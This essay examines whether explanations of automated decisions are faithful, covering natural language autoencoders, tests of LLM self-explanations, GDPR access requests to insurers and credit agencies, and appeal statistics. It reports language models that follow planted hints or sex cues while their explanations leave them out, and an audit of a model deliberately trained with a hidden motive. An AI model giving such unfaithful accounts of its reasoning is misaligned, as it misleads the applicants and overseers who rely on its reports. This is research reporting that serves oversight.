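In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method that needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation (here, the whole list of numbers for one token at one layer) and writes a description of it. The other, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

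FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting style. Training on the summaries alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, so a fair part of the final score may come from describing the text.

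The descriptions also appear to capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit", the word it went on to rhyme with. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and pushed the model's own activations in the direction of the difference. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. Changing the model's behaviour in this way is stronger evidence than finding that a related concept was active.

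In a case closer to a decision about a person, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that misleading cues had made it fixate on the idea that the user wasn't a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data. An employer would want to know if a model that screens job applicants was making the same kind of guess.

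The descriptions are much less reliable on details. For the rabbit couplet, the verbalizer wrongly described the text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". For a text about a historical dynasty, it might name a king whom the text never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that such false claims do not become rarer with more training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the descriptions for general themes and confirming them by other means. A refusal letter has to get the details right, because the applicant needs to know exactly why the lender turned her down.

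The method also takes a lot of compute, since the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens about each activation. Training a new autoencoder for every customised copy of a model would take even more, so *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) use existing autoencoders, without retraining, on customised copies.

Other new work examines what else the activations contain. *PRISM* (2026) aims to recover the instructions a model is following from its activations as it writes, without access to the prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) includes a test of whether descriptions reveal the native language of people who wrote essays in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more basic objection in its title. For example, a description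 may correctly identify that a model has registered a missed payment but not explain how this led to a refusal.

### Letters to the public

None of these papers documents which method companies now use for rejection letters. Narratives based on Shapley values are the most practical option for scoring models. Zytek and colleagues paid less than half a cent to write and grade each one, and a data scientist surveyed by Martens and colleagues suggested using them "when formulating a rejection to a specific customer". Asking a language model for its reasons is even easier, which may tempt companies that use one to make decisions. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

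None of the papers on reading activations tested the resulting text on lay readers, including people trying to contest a decision. This is a major gap, because these methods are the most direct attempt to describe what happened inside a language model. So far, their developers have mostly tested them as tools for auditors. In one of Anthropic's tests, an auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model deliberately trained to misbehave. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% with other tools. An applicant who receives an explanation in a letter can't follow up a vague or partly false lead with further tests, as an auditor can.

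## Testing whether a summary is faithful to the model

A company can ask customers whether they like its refusal letters, but it needs a different test to find out whether the letters are true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate plausibility from faithfulness. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst kind. For example, a judge might rely on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, wrongly believing that the accompanying explanation describes how the model made it.

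### Why readers can't judge faithfulness

People who read an explanation don't know how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that if readers did know, they wouldn't need the explanation. Readers can only judge whether the reasons are ones they would expect. An applicant on a low income may believe that her income was the problem, however the lender's model used it. Researchers can't test faithfulness by comparing explanations with an expert's reasons either, because a model may decide for bad reasons, and a faithful explanation has to report those.

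Showing that explanations help people make better decisions also doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that explains each answer by highlighting random words in a text when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

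*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites an experiment in which people found language models' explanations of their own behavior very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the model. Testing faithfulness requires experimenting on the model and comparing the results with the explanation.

### Changing the cited factor

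The simplest test is to change the factor that a letter cites and run the model again. Suppose the invented lender's letter says it refused the applicant because of "short employment". A tester changes her length of employment from one year to ten. Her score stays at 10 because the lender's rule doesn't use length of employment, so the letter fails the test. A letter that cites her missed payment passes, because removing it raises her score to 40.

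A letter can pass and still leave out something important. "Your income was too low" passes even though it doesn't mention the missed payment. To find omissions, the tester also has to change inputs the letter doesn't mention.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, citing skills, traits and ages. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Sex affected the choice, but none of the explanations mentioned it.

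A letter can also fail the test unfairly. Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has a missed payment or a debt ratio above 60 per cent. An applicant with both would still be refused if either one were removed, so a tester who changed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Small changes can also mislead testers. At the first lender, cutting the debt ratio from 80 to 70 per cent raises the score from 10 to 15, but the applicant is still refused. Testers therefore need to check the score as well as the decision, and to try changes in combination.

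### Adding an influence

Nobody knows everything that influences a language model, but a tester can add an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it. The tester asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. Models followed the cues without mentioning them in their step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on newer models that reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in those tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

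Young then ran the same kind of test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included one. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Some newer models can therefore do much better than the two that Chen and colleagues tested.

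Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A company that copied a model's final answer into its letter would often leave out an influence mentioned in the reasoning. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may be missing because a short answer omits most of the reasoning.

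The percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with its user, some methods' classifications matched little more often than they would by chance.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Any short account of a model's calculations has to leave things out. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning counted as faithful under other tests. When models could generate more text, the hint appeared in their reasoning up to 90% of the time in some settings. These findings are a good reason not to call every omission a falsehood, but an applicant still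 won't know what to contest if her letter leaves out something that changed the decision.

The test may also become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores hints gives testers nothing to check. A model that always mentions a hint in a quiz might still not mention that an applicant's address influenced its decision.

### Comparing stated and measured influence

Matton and colleagues developed the nurse experiment into a score that covers every concept in a question, so testers don't have to guess in advance which influences a model's explanation might leave out. A second language model lists the concepts, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question, changing or removing one concept at a time. The model being tested then answers each version 50 times.

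The *measured influence* of a concept is how far changing it shifts the answers. If p(y) is the share of responses that give answer y to the original question, and p′(y) is the share after the change, the shift is

D = Σ p′(y) × log[ p′(y) / p(y) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the method averages D over the different changes. In the nurse example, the older candidate's share rose from 26% to 70% and the younger candidate's fell from 74% to 30%. With natural logarithms, D = 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. If the swap had left the shares unchanged, D would have been 0.

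The *stated influence* of a concept is the share of explanations that give it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the model cites concepts in proportion to their influence, and negative if the model mostly cites the least influential ones. The table gives average scores for 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% credible intervals.

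| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, all of which are now old. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answers most (0.32), but none of its explanations included this. All of them included her blood pressure and pulse, which had much less influence (0.07).

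A model can score well for faithfulness even when its explanations leave out an important influence. One social bias question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. The men's wealth had a large influence on GPT-3.5's answers (0.28), but only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth. The model still scored 0.72, because it always cited the men's tasks, which had slightly more influence (0.37). A lender could score well in the same way if its letters always gave the main reason for a decision but never mentioned that the applicant's sex also affected it.

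The method also depends on the second model's rewriting, which sometimes contains errors. It can fail when concepts are related. For example, changing an applicant's salary but not her job title may produce a combination that no real applicant would have.

### Predicting the model's other decisions

Another test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used real records, such as those of patients or employees, and paired each with another that differed in at most two features. A predictor sees the model's decision on one record and predicts its decision on the other, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

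gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models from families such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%. These results are the best evidence that language models' explanations of themselves contain information about how they decide.

But much of that information may not be specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in the other four families it fell by 1.7 to 3 percentage points. The models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as a sign of self-knowledge. But explanations from a model with no access to the first one's workings still produced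 around nine-tenths of the gain. This may be because different models reason alike, or because any sensible explanation of the answer helps.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, killing the men. An employer's letter could likewise cite a neutral principle that the model would not apply if the candidate were a man.

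The predictors in these tests were language models, and people seem to gain less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while language models doing the same kind of task in the study's larger experiment improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points. The explanations also raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some people switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

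An explanation can also help readers predict a model's decisions without being faithful. If a lender's model uses only income, the explanation "We refuse people from poor districts" might still help a reader predict its decisions, because people in poor districts tend to have lower incomes. But the explanation would be false, and it could lead an applicant to contest the use of her address when the model never used it.

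### Testing descriptions of a model's internals

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested the objection that decoders merely reconstruct the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, they gave a decoder's questions to a model that saw the text but no activations. On six sets of factual questions about Llama 3.1, a decoder trained with the LatentQA method got 64% right, and so did the text-only model. With Ministral, another small model, the decoder got 61% and the text-only model 68%. Good results on these tests therefore don't show that a decoder has found anything inside a model.

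A stricter test uses planted facts. Li's team trained Llama on biographies of invented people, then asked the decoder about them. When the facts matched what one might expect from the names, the decoder got the person's country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that the names were no longer a clue, it was right 3% of the time. When both the people and the facts were pure fantasy, it got nothing right. In another experiment, the researchers trained the decoder, rather than the model it was reading, on the fantasy facts. The decoder then gave these facts in 12% to 45% of its answers, depending on the topic, although the model it was reading had never learned them.

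This would be dangerous in a decision about a person. A decoder might take a job applicant's name, add a stereotype of its own, and present it as if it came from the employer's model. Newer activation oracles have done better, so decoders can recover some hidden information. But anyone relying on a decoder should first compare it with a text-only model and test it on planted facts.

Researchers can also train models to make decisions for known reasons. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), they trained language models on choices made with randomly generated weights for different attributes, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each one. The models could report their weights, and further training made their reports more accurate, even about weights the researchers hadn't taught them. A lender would need similar information about a model that assesses applicants. But models may report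 a deliberately taught rule more easily than habits they picked up from ordinary text.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users of natural language autoencoders treat the reconstruction score as a test of faithfulness, although the score rates the whole description, not each claim in it. For example, a description might read "the applicant missed a payment, and this is why the model is refusing". The first half alone could produce a good reconstruction even if the second half were false.

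To test the second half, a researcher would have to alter the part of the activation that represents the missed payment and see whether the model still refused. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this kind of intervention tests faithfulness directly, because it checks whether a state plays the role the explanation gives it. The rabbit-to-mouse experiment with Claude was this kind of test.

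More training doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether descriptions can reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model silently made something up. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but extended training could make some worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that slows the growth of false claims and aims to keep the descriptions readable.

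### Why attribution methods can disagree

Two methods can produce different reasons for the same decision without either being wrong. Suppose the invented lender subtracts another 24 points from the score of anyone with both an income below 42,000 and a debt ratio above 60 per cent. The refused applicant's score then falls from 10 to −14, 79 points below the average applicant's 65.

Shapley values divide the 79 points among the inputs, splitting the penalty equally between income and debt ratio. A simpler method replaces one of her inputs at a time with the average applicant's value and records how much her score rises. Replacing either her income or her debt ratio removes the whole penalty.

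| Input | Shapley value | Rise in score if only this input changes | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | −30 | 30 | 16 (refused) |
| Debt ratio | −27 | 39 | 25 (approved) |
| Income | −22 | 34 | 20 (approved) |

Shapley values rank the missed payment first, while the simpler method ranks it last. Shapley values divide the gap between her and the average applicant among the inputs, whereas the simpler method measures the difference each input would have made on its own. A letter based on Shapley values would name the missed payment as the main reason, although removing it alone would not have got her the loan. LIME, the straight-line method, might give yet another order, depending on how wide a range around her actual figures it covers.

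A lender that can choose among explanation methods can influence which reasons it reports, and companies can also deliberately make explanations misleading when they add them after a decision. A letter to an applicant should therefore give the reasons and state what its ranking of them measures. Jacovi and Goldberg thought any explanation simpler than the model would be wrong about some cases, so they proposed measuring how faithful explanations are for particular tasks, or even single decisions. An applicant needs the letter to be right about her own case, regardless of how well the method scores on average.

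### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using models simple enough to understand, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The invented lender's original rule is such a model. An applicant who has the formula and her own data can check any letter about the rule by hand, without needing a second model to approximate the first.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model interpretable doesn't make it so. Many researchers had treated attention, the part of a language model that weighs the words in its input, as a built-in explanation. Later work cast doubt on whether it reflected how the models produce their outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg want built-in explanations to pass the same tests as any others.

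Even a simple model leaves some problems. A lender still has to choose a baseline before it can rank the reasons for its decision on an applicant, and a points system with hundreds of inputs still needs a summary, which could be wrong. An employer may not find a simple model that reads CVs well. A loan applicant also has to trust that the lender used the formula it sent her.

### Who can run the tests

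Most of these tests require running the model repeatedly with altered inputs, which an applicant can't do. The companies that build language models can, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that none of the leading developers reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically. Better reporting would still reveal little about a particular lender's letters, because results vary by task. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, the average gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas, so a lender would have to test its own model on its own kind of decision.

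CK's case shows what an outsider would need to check a conventional credit score. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert appointed by the Vienna court said the firm should give her at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
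- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

With these, CK could have recalculated her score and checked that the firm had put her in the right bands. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could verify the information.

The invented lender shows why other applicants' scores matter. It could send the applicant a false formula, 2 × income − 70. This gives her the correct score of 10 and the correct advice that an income of 45,000 would have been enough, but it hides the effect of her missed payment and her debts. Checking the formula against her own file would not reveal the error, but checking it against the average applicant's would, because the formula gives that person 20 points and the lender's records show 65.

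The Vienna court worried that without a check like this, companies could give people incorrect information. But other people's scores are personal data, and the formula may be a trade secret. A company that objects on either ground must give the material to a supervisory authority or a court, which can pass some or all of it to the applicant. Supervisory authorities are well placed to test an explanation, because they can demand any information they need for their work and their staff are bound to secrecy. The Court of Justice told authorities and courts to weigh the competing rights, but did not say that they must check whether the explanation is true.

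The expert's list suits a points system. A language model has no short formula and no fixed value for each factor, so disclosing all its weights would be of little use to CK or a judge. With such a model, it is more practical to change the inputs and see how the output changes.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Matthew Stewart proposes that people should have a right to test the system themselves. His proposal is similar to Huang and Grote's but more detailed. Someone refused a job or a loan would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the same version of the system that made the decision. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the scores, but not how the model worked. In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71.

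An applicant would have grounds for an appeal if a change turned her rejection into an acceptance, moved her by more than 15 percentile points, or moved her by more than 5 when she was already close to the threshold. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but wouldn't automatically have to reverse the decision. Stewart designed the right mainly to uncover unjustified treatment, but an applicant could also use it to check her letter by changing the factor it cites and seeing whether her score moves.

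The limit of 50 queries could be too high for some models and too low for others. Stewart intends it to stop people from copying the model, but four queries would be enough to copy the invented lender's. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and Matton and colleagues needed 50 responses to each version of a question. An applicant who did the same would use all 50 queries on the first version, before she could test any change. Stewart proposes standard sets of 10 to 15 queries for characteristics such as age and race, and publicly funded services to help with the rest.

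A company could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system, much as carmakers have cheated in emissions tests. An applicant could not detect this from her own 50 queries. Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators, compulsory records of any difference between the two systems, and penalties.

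## What happens when people use explanation rights in practice

In spring 2021, 12 people in Germany asked their household insurers whether an automated system had made decisions about them and, if so, how it worked. They were customers of 11 insurers, including nine of the ten largest in the country. None was an expert in insurance, computing or data protection, and none had used this right before. Researchers watched them look for where to send the request and later went through the replies with them.

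### Twelve requests to German insurers

Many of the customers searched near the top of the insurer's home page, under headings such as "customer portal", but the link they needed was at the bottom, under "data protection". One insurer listed customers' rights only in a PDF several pages long. A customer who had to open it said that with so much clicking and searching, "I just don't feel like it".

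The researchers then gave everyone the same formal letter to send. The replies therefore show how insurers answer someone who cites the right law. People who write in their own words might get worse answers.

Ten of the 12 requests received a reply within four weeks. One reply took more than four months, and one request was never answered. When the customer who had made the unanswered request telephoned after two months, the insurer said that nobody checked the email address it had published for such requests.

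The insurers' replies ranged from three sentences to six pages. One insurer sent a form asking for consent to advertising. Another sent all the data it held about the customer, without saying whether an automated system had used any of it. A third referred its customer to Article 10 of the industry's code of conduct, although the useful information was in Article 13. Two insurers cited trade secrets. One said that it had made no automated decision, which is a complete answer if true.

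The most useful reply listed all the information used to set the premium and gave its weight in figures and percentages, so the customer could see which changes might lower the price. Another insurer received two of the requests and answered them differently. One customer got only a list of factors. The other learned that the insurer multiplies an area-based rate for each risk by the size of the home, then subtracts discounts and adds tax. This second reply nearly gave a formula but didn't apply it to the customer's own data, so the customer couldn't check the premium.

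Customers whose insurers had missed the point of their question felt less certain than before they asked. But the researchers didn't test anyone's understanding, and the customers asked because of the study, not because an insurer had turned them down. The replies also came four years before the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in CK's case that a company can't answer a request for an explanation just by citing trade secrets.

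### Requests elsewhere

Between December 2018 and May 2021, volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden sent similar letters to 26 home insurers. Two never answered. Two Danish insurers gave the exact discounts behind the customer's price, while others named a few typical factors or said their calculations were confidential.

Some insurers denied that they had made an automated decision. A Finnish company said that a price is an offer, not a decision. Another said that an employee took part in every calculation, and a Polish insurer said that its software only played a supporting role. These claims may be true, and if they are, the GDPR may not entitle the customer to an explanation. But customers can't check these claims any more than they could have checked an explanation, so a company can end a request for an explanation with one sentence about its procedures.

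Data protection authorities have had a similar impression. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, surveyed the authorities of 30 European countries, 21 of which replied, and interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations. Respondents thought companies should disclose most of the kinds of information listed in the survey, but said companies rarely or never did. These are the views of people who handle complaints and so probably see the worst cases.

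People often have to persist when they request their personal data, whether or not an automated decision is involved. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a set of requests in which 56% needed a reminder before anyone sent more than an automatic reply, and 13% needed more than four reminders. *Let My Data Go* (2026) cites a study in which over 40% of registered data brokers didn't respond to researchers' requests. Large online services seem to do better. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found the process satisfactory at nearly all the services it covered, although some replies were much easier to understand than others.

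There seems to be no published audit of whether American lenders' refusal letters are specific, readable or understood. An audit would be fairly easy to start, because applicants could hand over copies of their letters.

### A credit score with published criteria

The German credit agency SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. In March 2026 it introduced a score of 100 to 999 points based on 12 criteria, which people can look up. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world. The score resembles the invented lender's rule more than most commercial scores do, so it is a good test of how people use an explanation that a company has tried to make clear.

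Over 900,000 new users registered with SCHUFA or its partner platform in the first five weeks, according to the trade association BIIA. They are still a small minority. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood how it worked.

The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) examined complaints made to its advice centres between March and May 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes people who lost points for moving house, switching to a cheaper bank account or never having needed a credit card. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another had more than 300,000 euros in available cash and no debts but scored only 695.

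These people understood what counted against them and objected to it. They would have done well on a comprehension test, and a clearer letter wouldn't have satisfied them. Other complaints were about the explanation itself. Some people asked SCHUFA why their score had dropped when the system changed, and it sent them only general information.

One person wanted to correct the record of how long they had lived at their address, which affects the score. SCHUFA required an official certificate, which the person would have to pay for. If the record was wrong, a better explanation would not have helped, because the obstacle was the cost of proving the error. vzbv selected particularly striking cases, so its analysis can't show how common these problems are.

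SCHUFA also faces a dispute over its replies to access requests. Noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, alleges that about 1.6 million people a year received incorrect replies because SCHUFA left out historical data, PPC Land reports. SCHUFA says it uses databases of such data to develop and check its scores and will defend the practice in court (MLex, *Schufa defends controversial credit database despite Noyb allegations*, 2026).

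### Winning an explanation

In a recent Austrian case, the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft automatically refused a man a contract because of an automated rating by the credit agency KSV1870. Nobody had told him about the rating. Represented by noyb, he complained to the Austrian data protection authority about the missing explanation. About a year later, the authority decided that the rating was unlawful, told both companies to give him a comprehensible explanation, and barred KSV1870 from rating him automatically again without his consent (noyb, 2025).

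But the authority accepted that the supplier could automate its own refusal because this was necessary for entering into a contract, according to the legal blog datenschutz notizen. He had won an explanation and stopped the agency from repeating the rating, but he had not won the energy contract. The decision wasn't final, and noyb expected the companies to appeal.

### A survey of 168 legal cases

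In *Beyond Explanation*, Matthew Stewart collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people or their representatives formally challenged an algorithmic decision. The cases concern jobs, credit, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. Of the 168, 120 had ended. Stewart counted a case as a success if it led to a judgment or regulatory finding against the organisation, a court order, or a settlement of at least 50,000 dollars.

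Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 finished cases in which they had obtained evidence about the system, but in only one of the 11 in which they had none. In that case, from 2021, California reversed mass lockouts caused by a system for detecting benefit fraud, after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

Stewart also recorded how good an explanation the organisation had given. This comparison bears most directly on explanation rights.

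| Explanation given | Succeeded, with evidence | Succeeded, without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

People with evidence nearly always won, even when the organisation had explained little. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

Stewart doesn't claim that evidence caused the successes. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Companies that fear what disclosure would reveal may settle. The survey also included only people who had reached a formal challenge, so it leaves out those who read a letter and gave up.

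The group without evidence is tiny, and its size is uncertain, with 11 cases in the main results but 13 in the table above. Stewart's text describes a case about LinkedIn's salary estimates as an example of losing despite having evidence, but the list of cases records it as having none. Stewart coded all the cases alone. When Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later, the evidence rating was the same in 47, which shows consistency, but a second person might have rated them differently.

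The definitions of evidence cause a more serious problem. In borderline cases, Stewart rated challengers as having partial evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claims were general. People who can say exactly what went wrong are more likely to win anyway. Stewart also counted the reasons given in an American credit refusal as partial evidence, so some of the successes attributed to evidence may have begun with an explanation. The survey therefore can't show that explanations are useless on their own.

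### What a letter would have shown

In one of the successes, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission claimed that hiring software used by iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, rejected older applicants. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Stewart credits the result to evidence of how the software had treated many applicants.

A letter telling a rejected applicant that other candidates were better qualified would have hidden the age-based pattern. An accurate letter would have exposed it immediately by saying that she was too old, but a company with such a rule has good reason not to send one. Comparing many applicants' results reveals the rule even if the company is dishonest.

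A letter can also describe a scoring system faithfully without revealing what is wrong with it. To adapt an example of Stewart's, suppose a tenant-screening system deducts points for any past eviction. An applicant learns from her letter that her eviction counted against her. She was evicted, so she sees no error. She doesn't learn that the system treats an eviction in retaliation for a complaint the same as one for unpaid rent. She would find that out only from the scoring rules or by testing the system with a different kind of eviction.

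In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of a risk score in sentencing a man who couldn't find out how the system had weighed the information about him. With a list of reasons, he could have seen which facts to dispute, but he would also have needed the weights to argue that some facts counted too heavily in the score.

### Appeals against refused medical care

Appeal statistics include far more people than court records do, because most people who contest a decision never go to court. The best figures come from Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover about half of the people in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The plans require doctors to get advance approval for some treatments, and insurers increasingly use software, including AI, to handle the requests.

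KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed. Appeals therefore improved the outcome for about 93 of every 1,000 refusals.

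KFF, a health policy research organisation, has since published 2025 figures for the largest insurers in three markets (*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 2026). The table gives their results for non-urgent requests.

| Market | Requests refused | Appealed refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid plans run by private insurers | 14% | 47% |
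| Federal insurance marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The drop from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that appeals have become less successful, because the newer figure covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers also didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so the share of refusals that people appealed in 2025 is unknown.

Neither set of figures separates automated decisions from human ones. KFF thinks the typical response time of about a day partly reflects AI and electronic systems, but a fast refusal may still come from a person. Automation is common in this area, but appeals against fully automated refusals could turn out better or worse than these figures suggest.

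A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, because the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. Reversal rates also depend on the procedure. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may make insurers more careful. The other two markets have no such automatic review, and their insurers reverse fewer refusals. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022, and only 28.7% of those appeals succeeded.

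If people had appealed the roughly 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals that went unchallenged in 2024, and had succeeded at the same rate as actual appeals, about 2.9 million would have been reversed. The true number is unknown but probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

But the unchallenged refusals probably weren't all sound. People appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024. If only the earlier appellants had good cases, the success rate should have fallen as more people appealed, but it stayed above 80% every year. This evidence is only suggestive, because the kinds of treatment that insurers refused may have changed over those years.

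Refusal rates also varied widely between insurers. In a federal inspector's report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026), insurers refused 12% of requests for nursing-facility care overall, but individual insurers' rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Some insurers may have had sicker patients or better paperwork, but with a range that wide, some patients probably received a refusal that another insurer would not have issued.

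The figures on credit report disputes are weaker. Stewart puts them at about 8 million a year among 200 million Americans who use credit, or 4%, but gives no source. The percentage also can't be compared with the Medicare figures, because it is a share of everyone with a credit history, most of whom may have nothing to dispute, and because people use these disputes to correct data, whether or not a lender has refused them.

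### Why so few people appeal

Some people don't understand the decision well enough to challenge it. In earlier research that KFF cites, a quarter of insured adults reported difficulty with specific terms their health insurer used. The true share may be higher, because people often overestimate what they understand.

Differences in how well customers understand their letters also can't easily explain why appeal rates vary so much between insurers. In 2024 they ranged from 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Unlike most insurers, Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may be less inclined to fight its decisions. Appeals against Kaiser's refusals also succeeded least often, at 51.0%, so more of those refusals may have been right.

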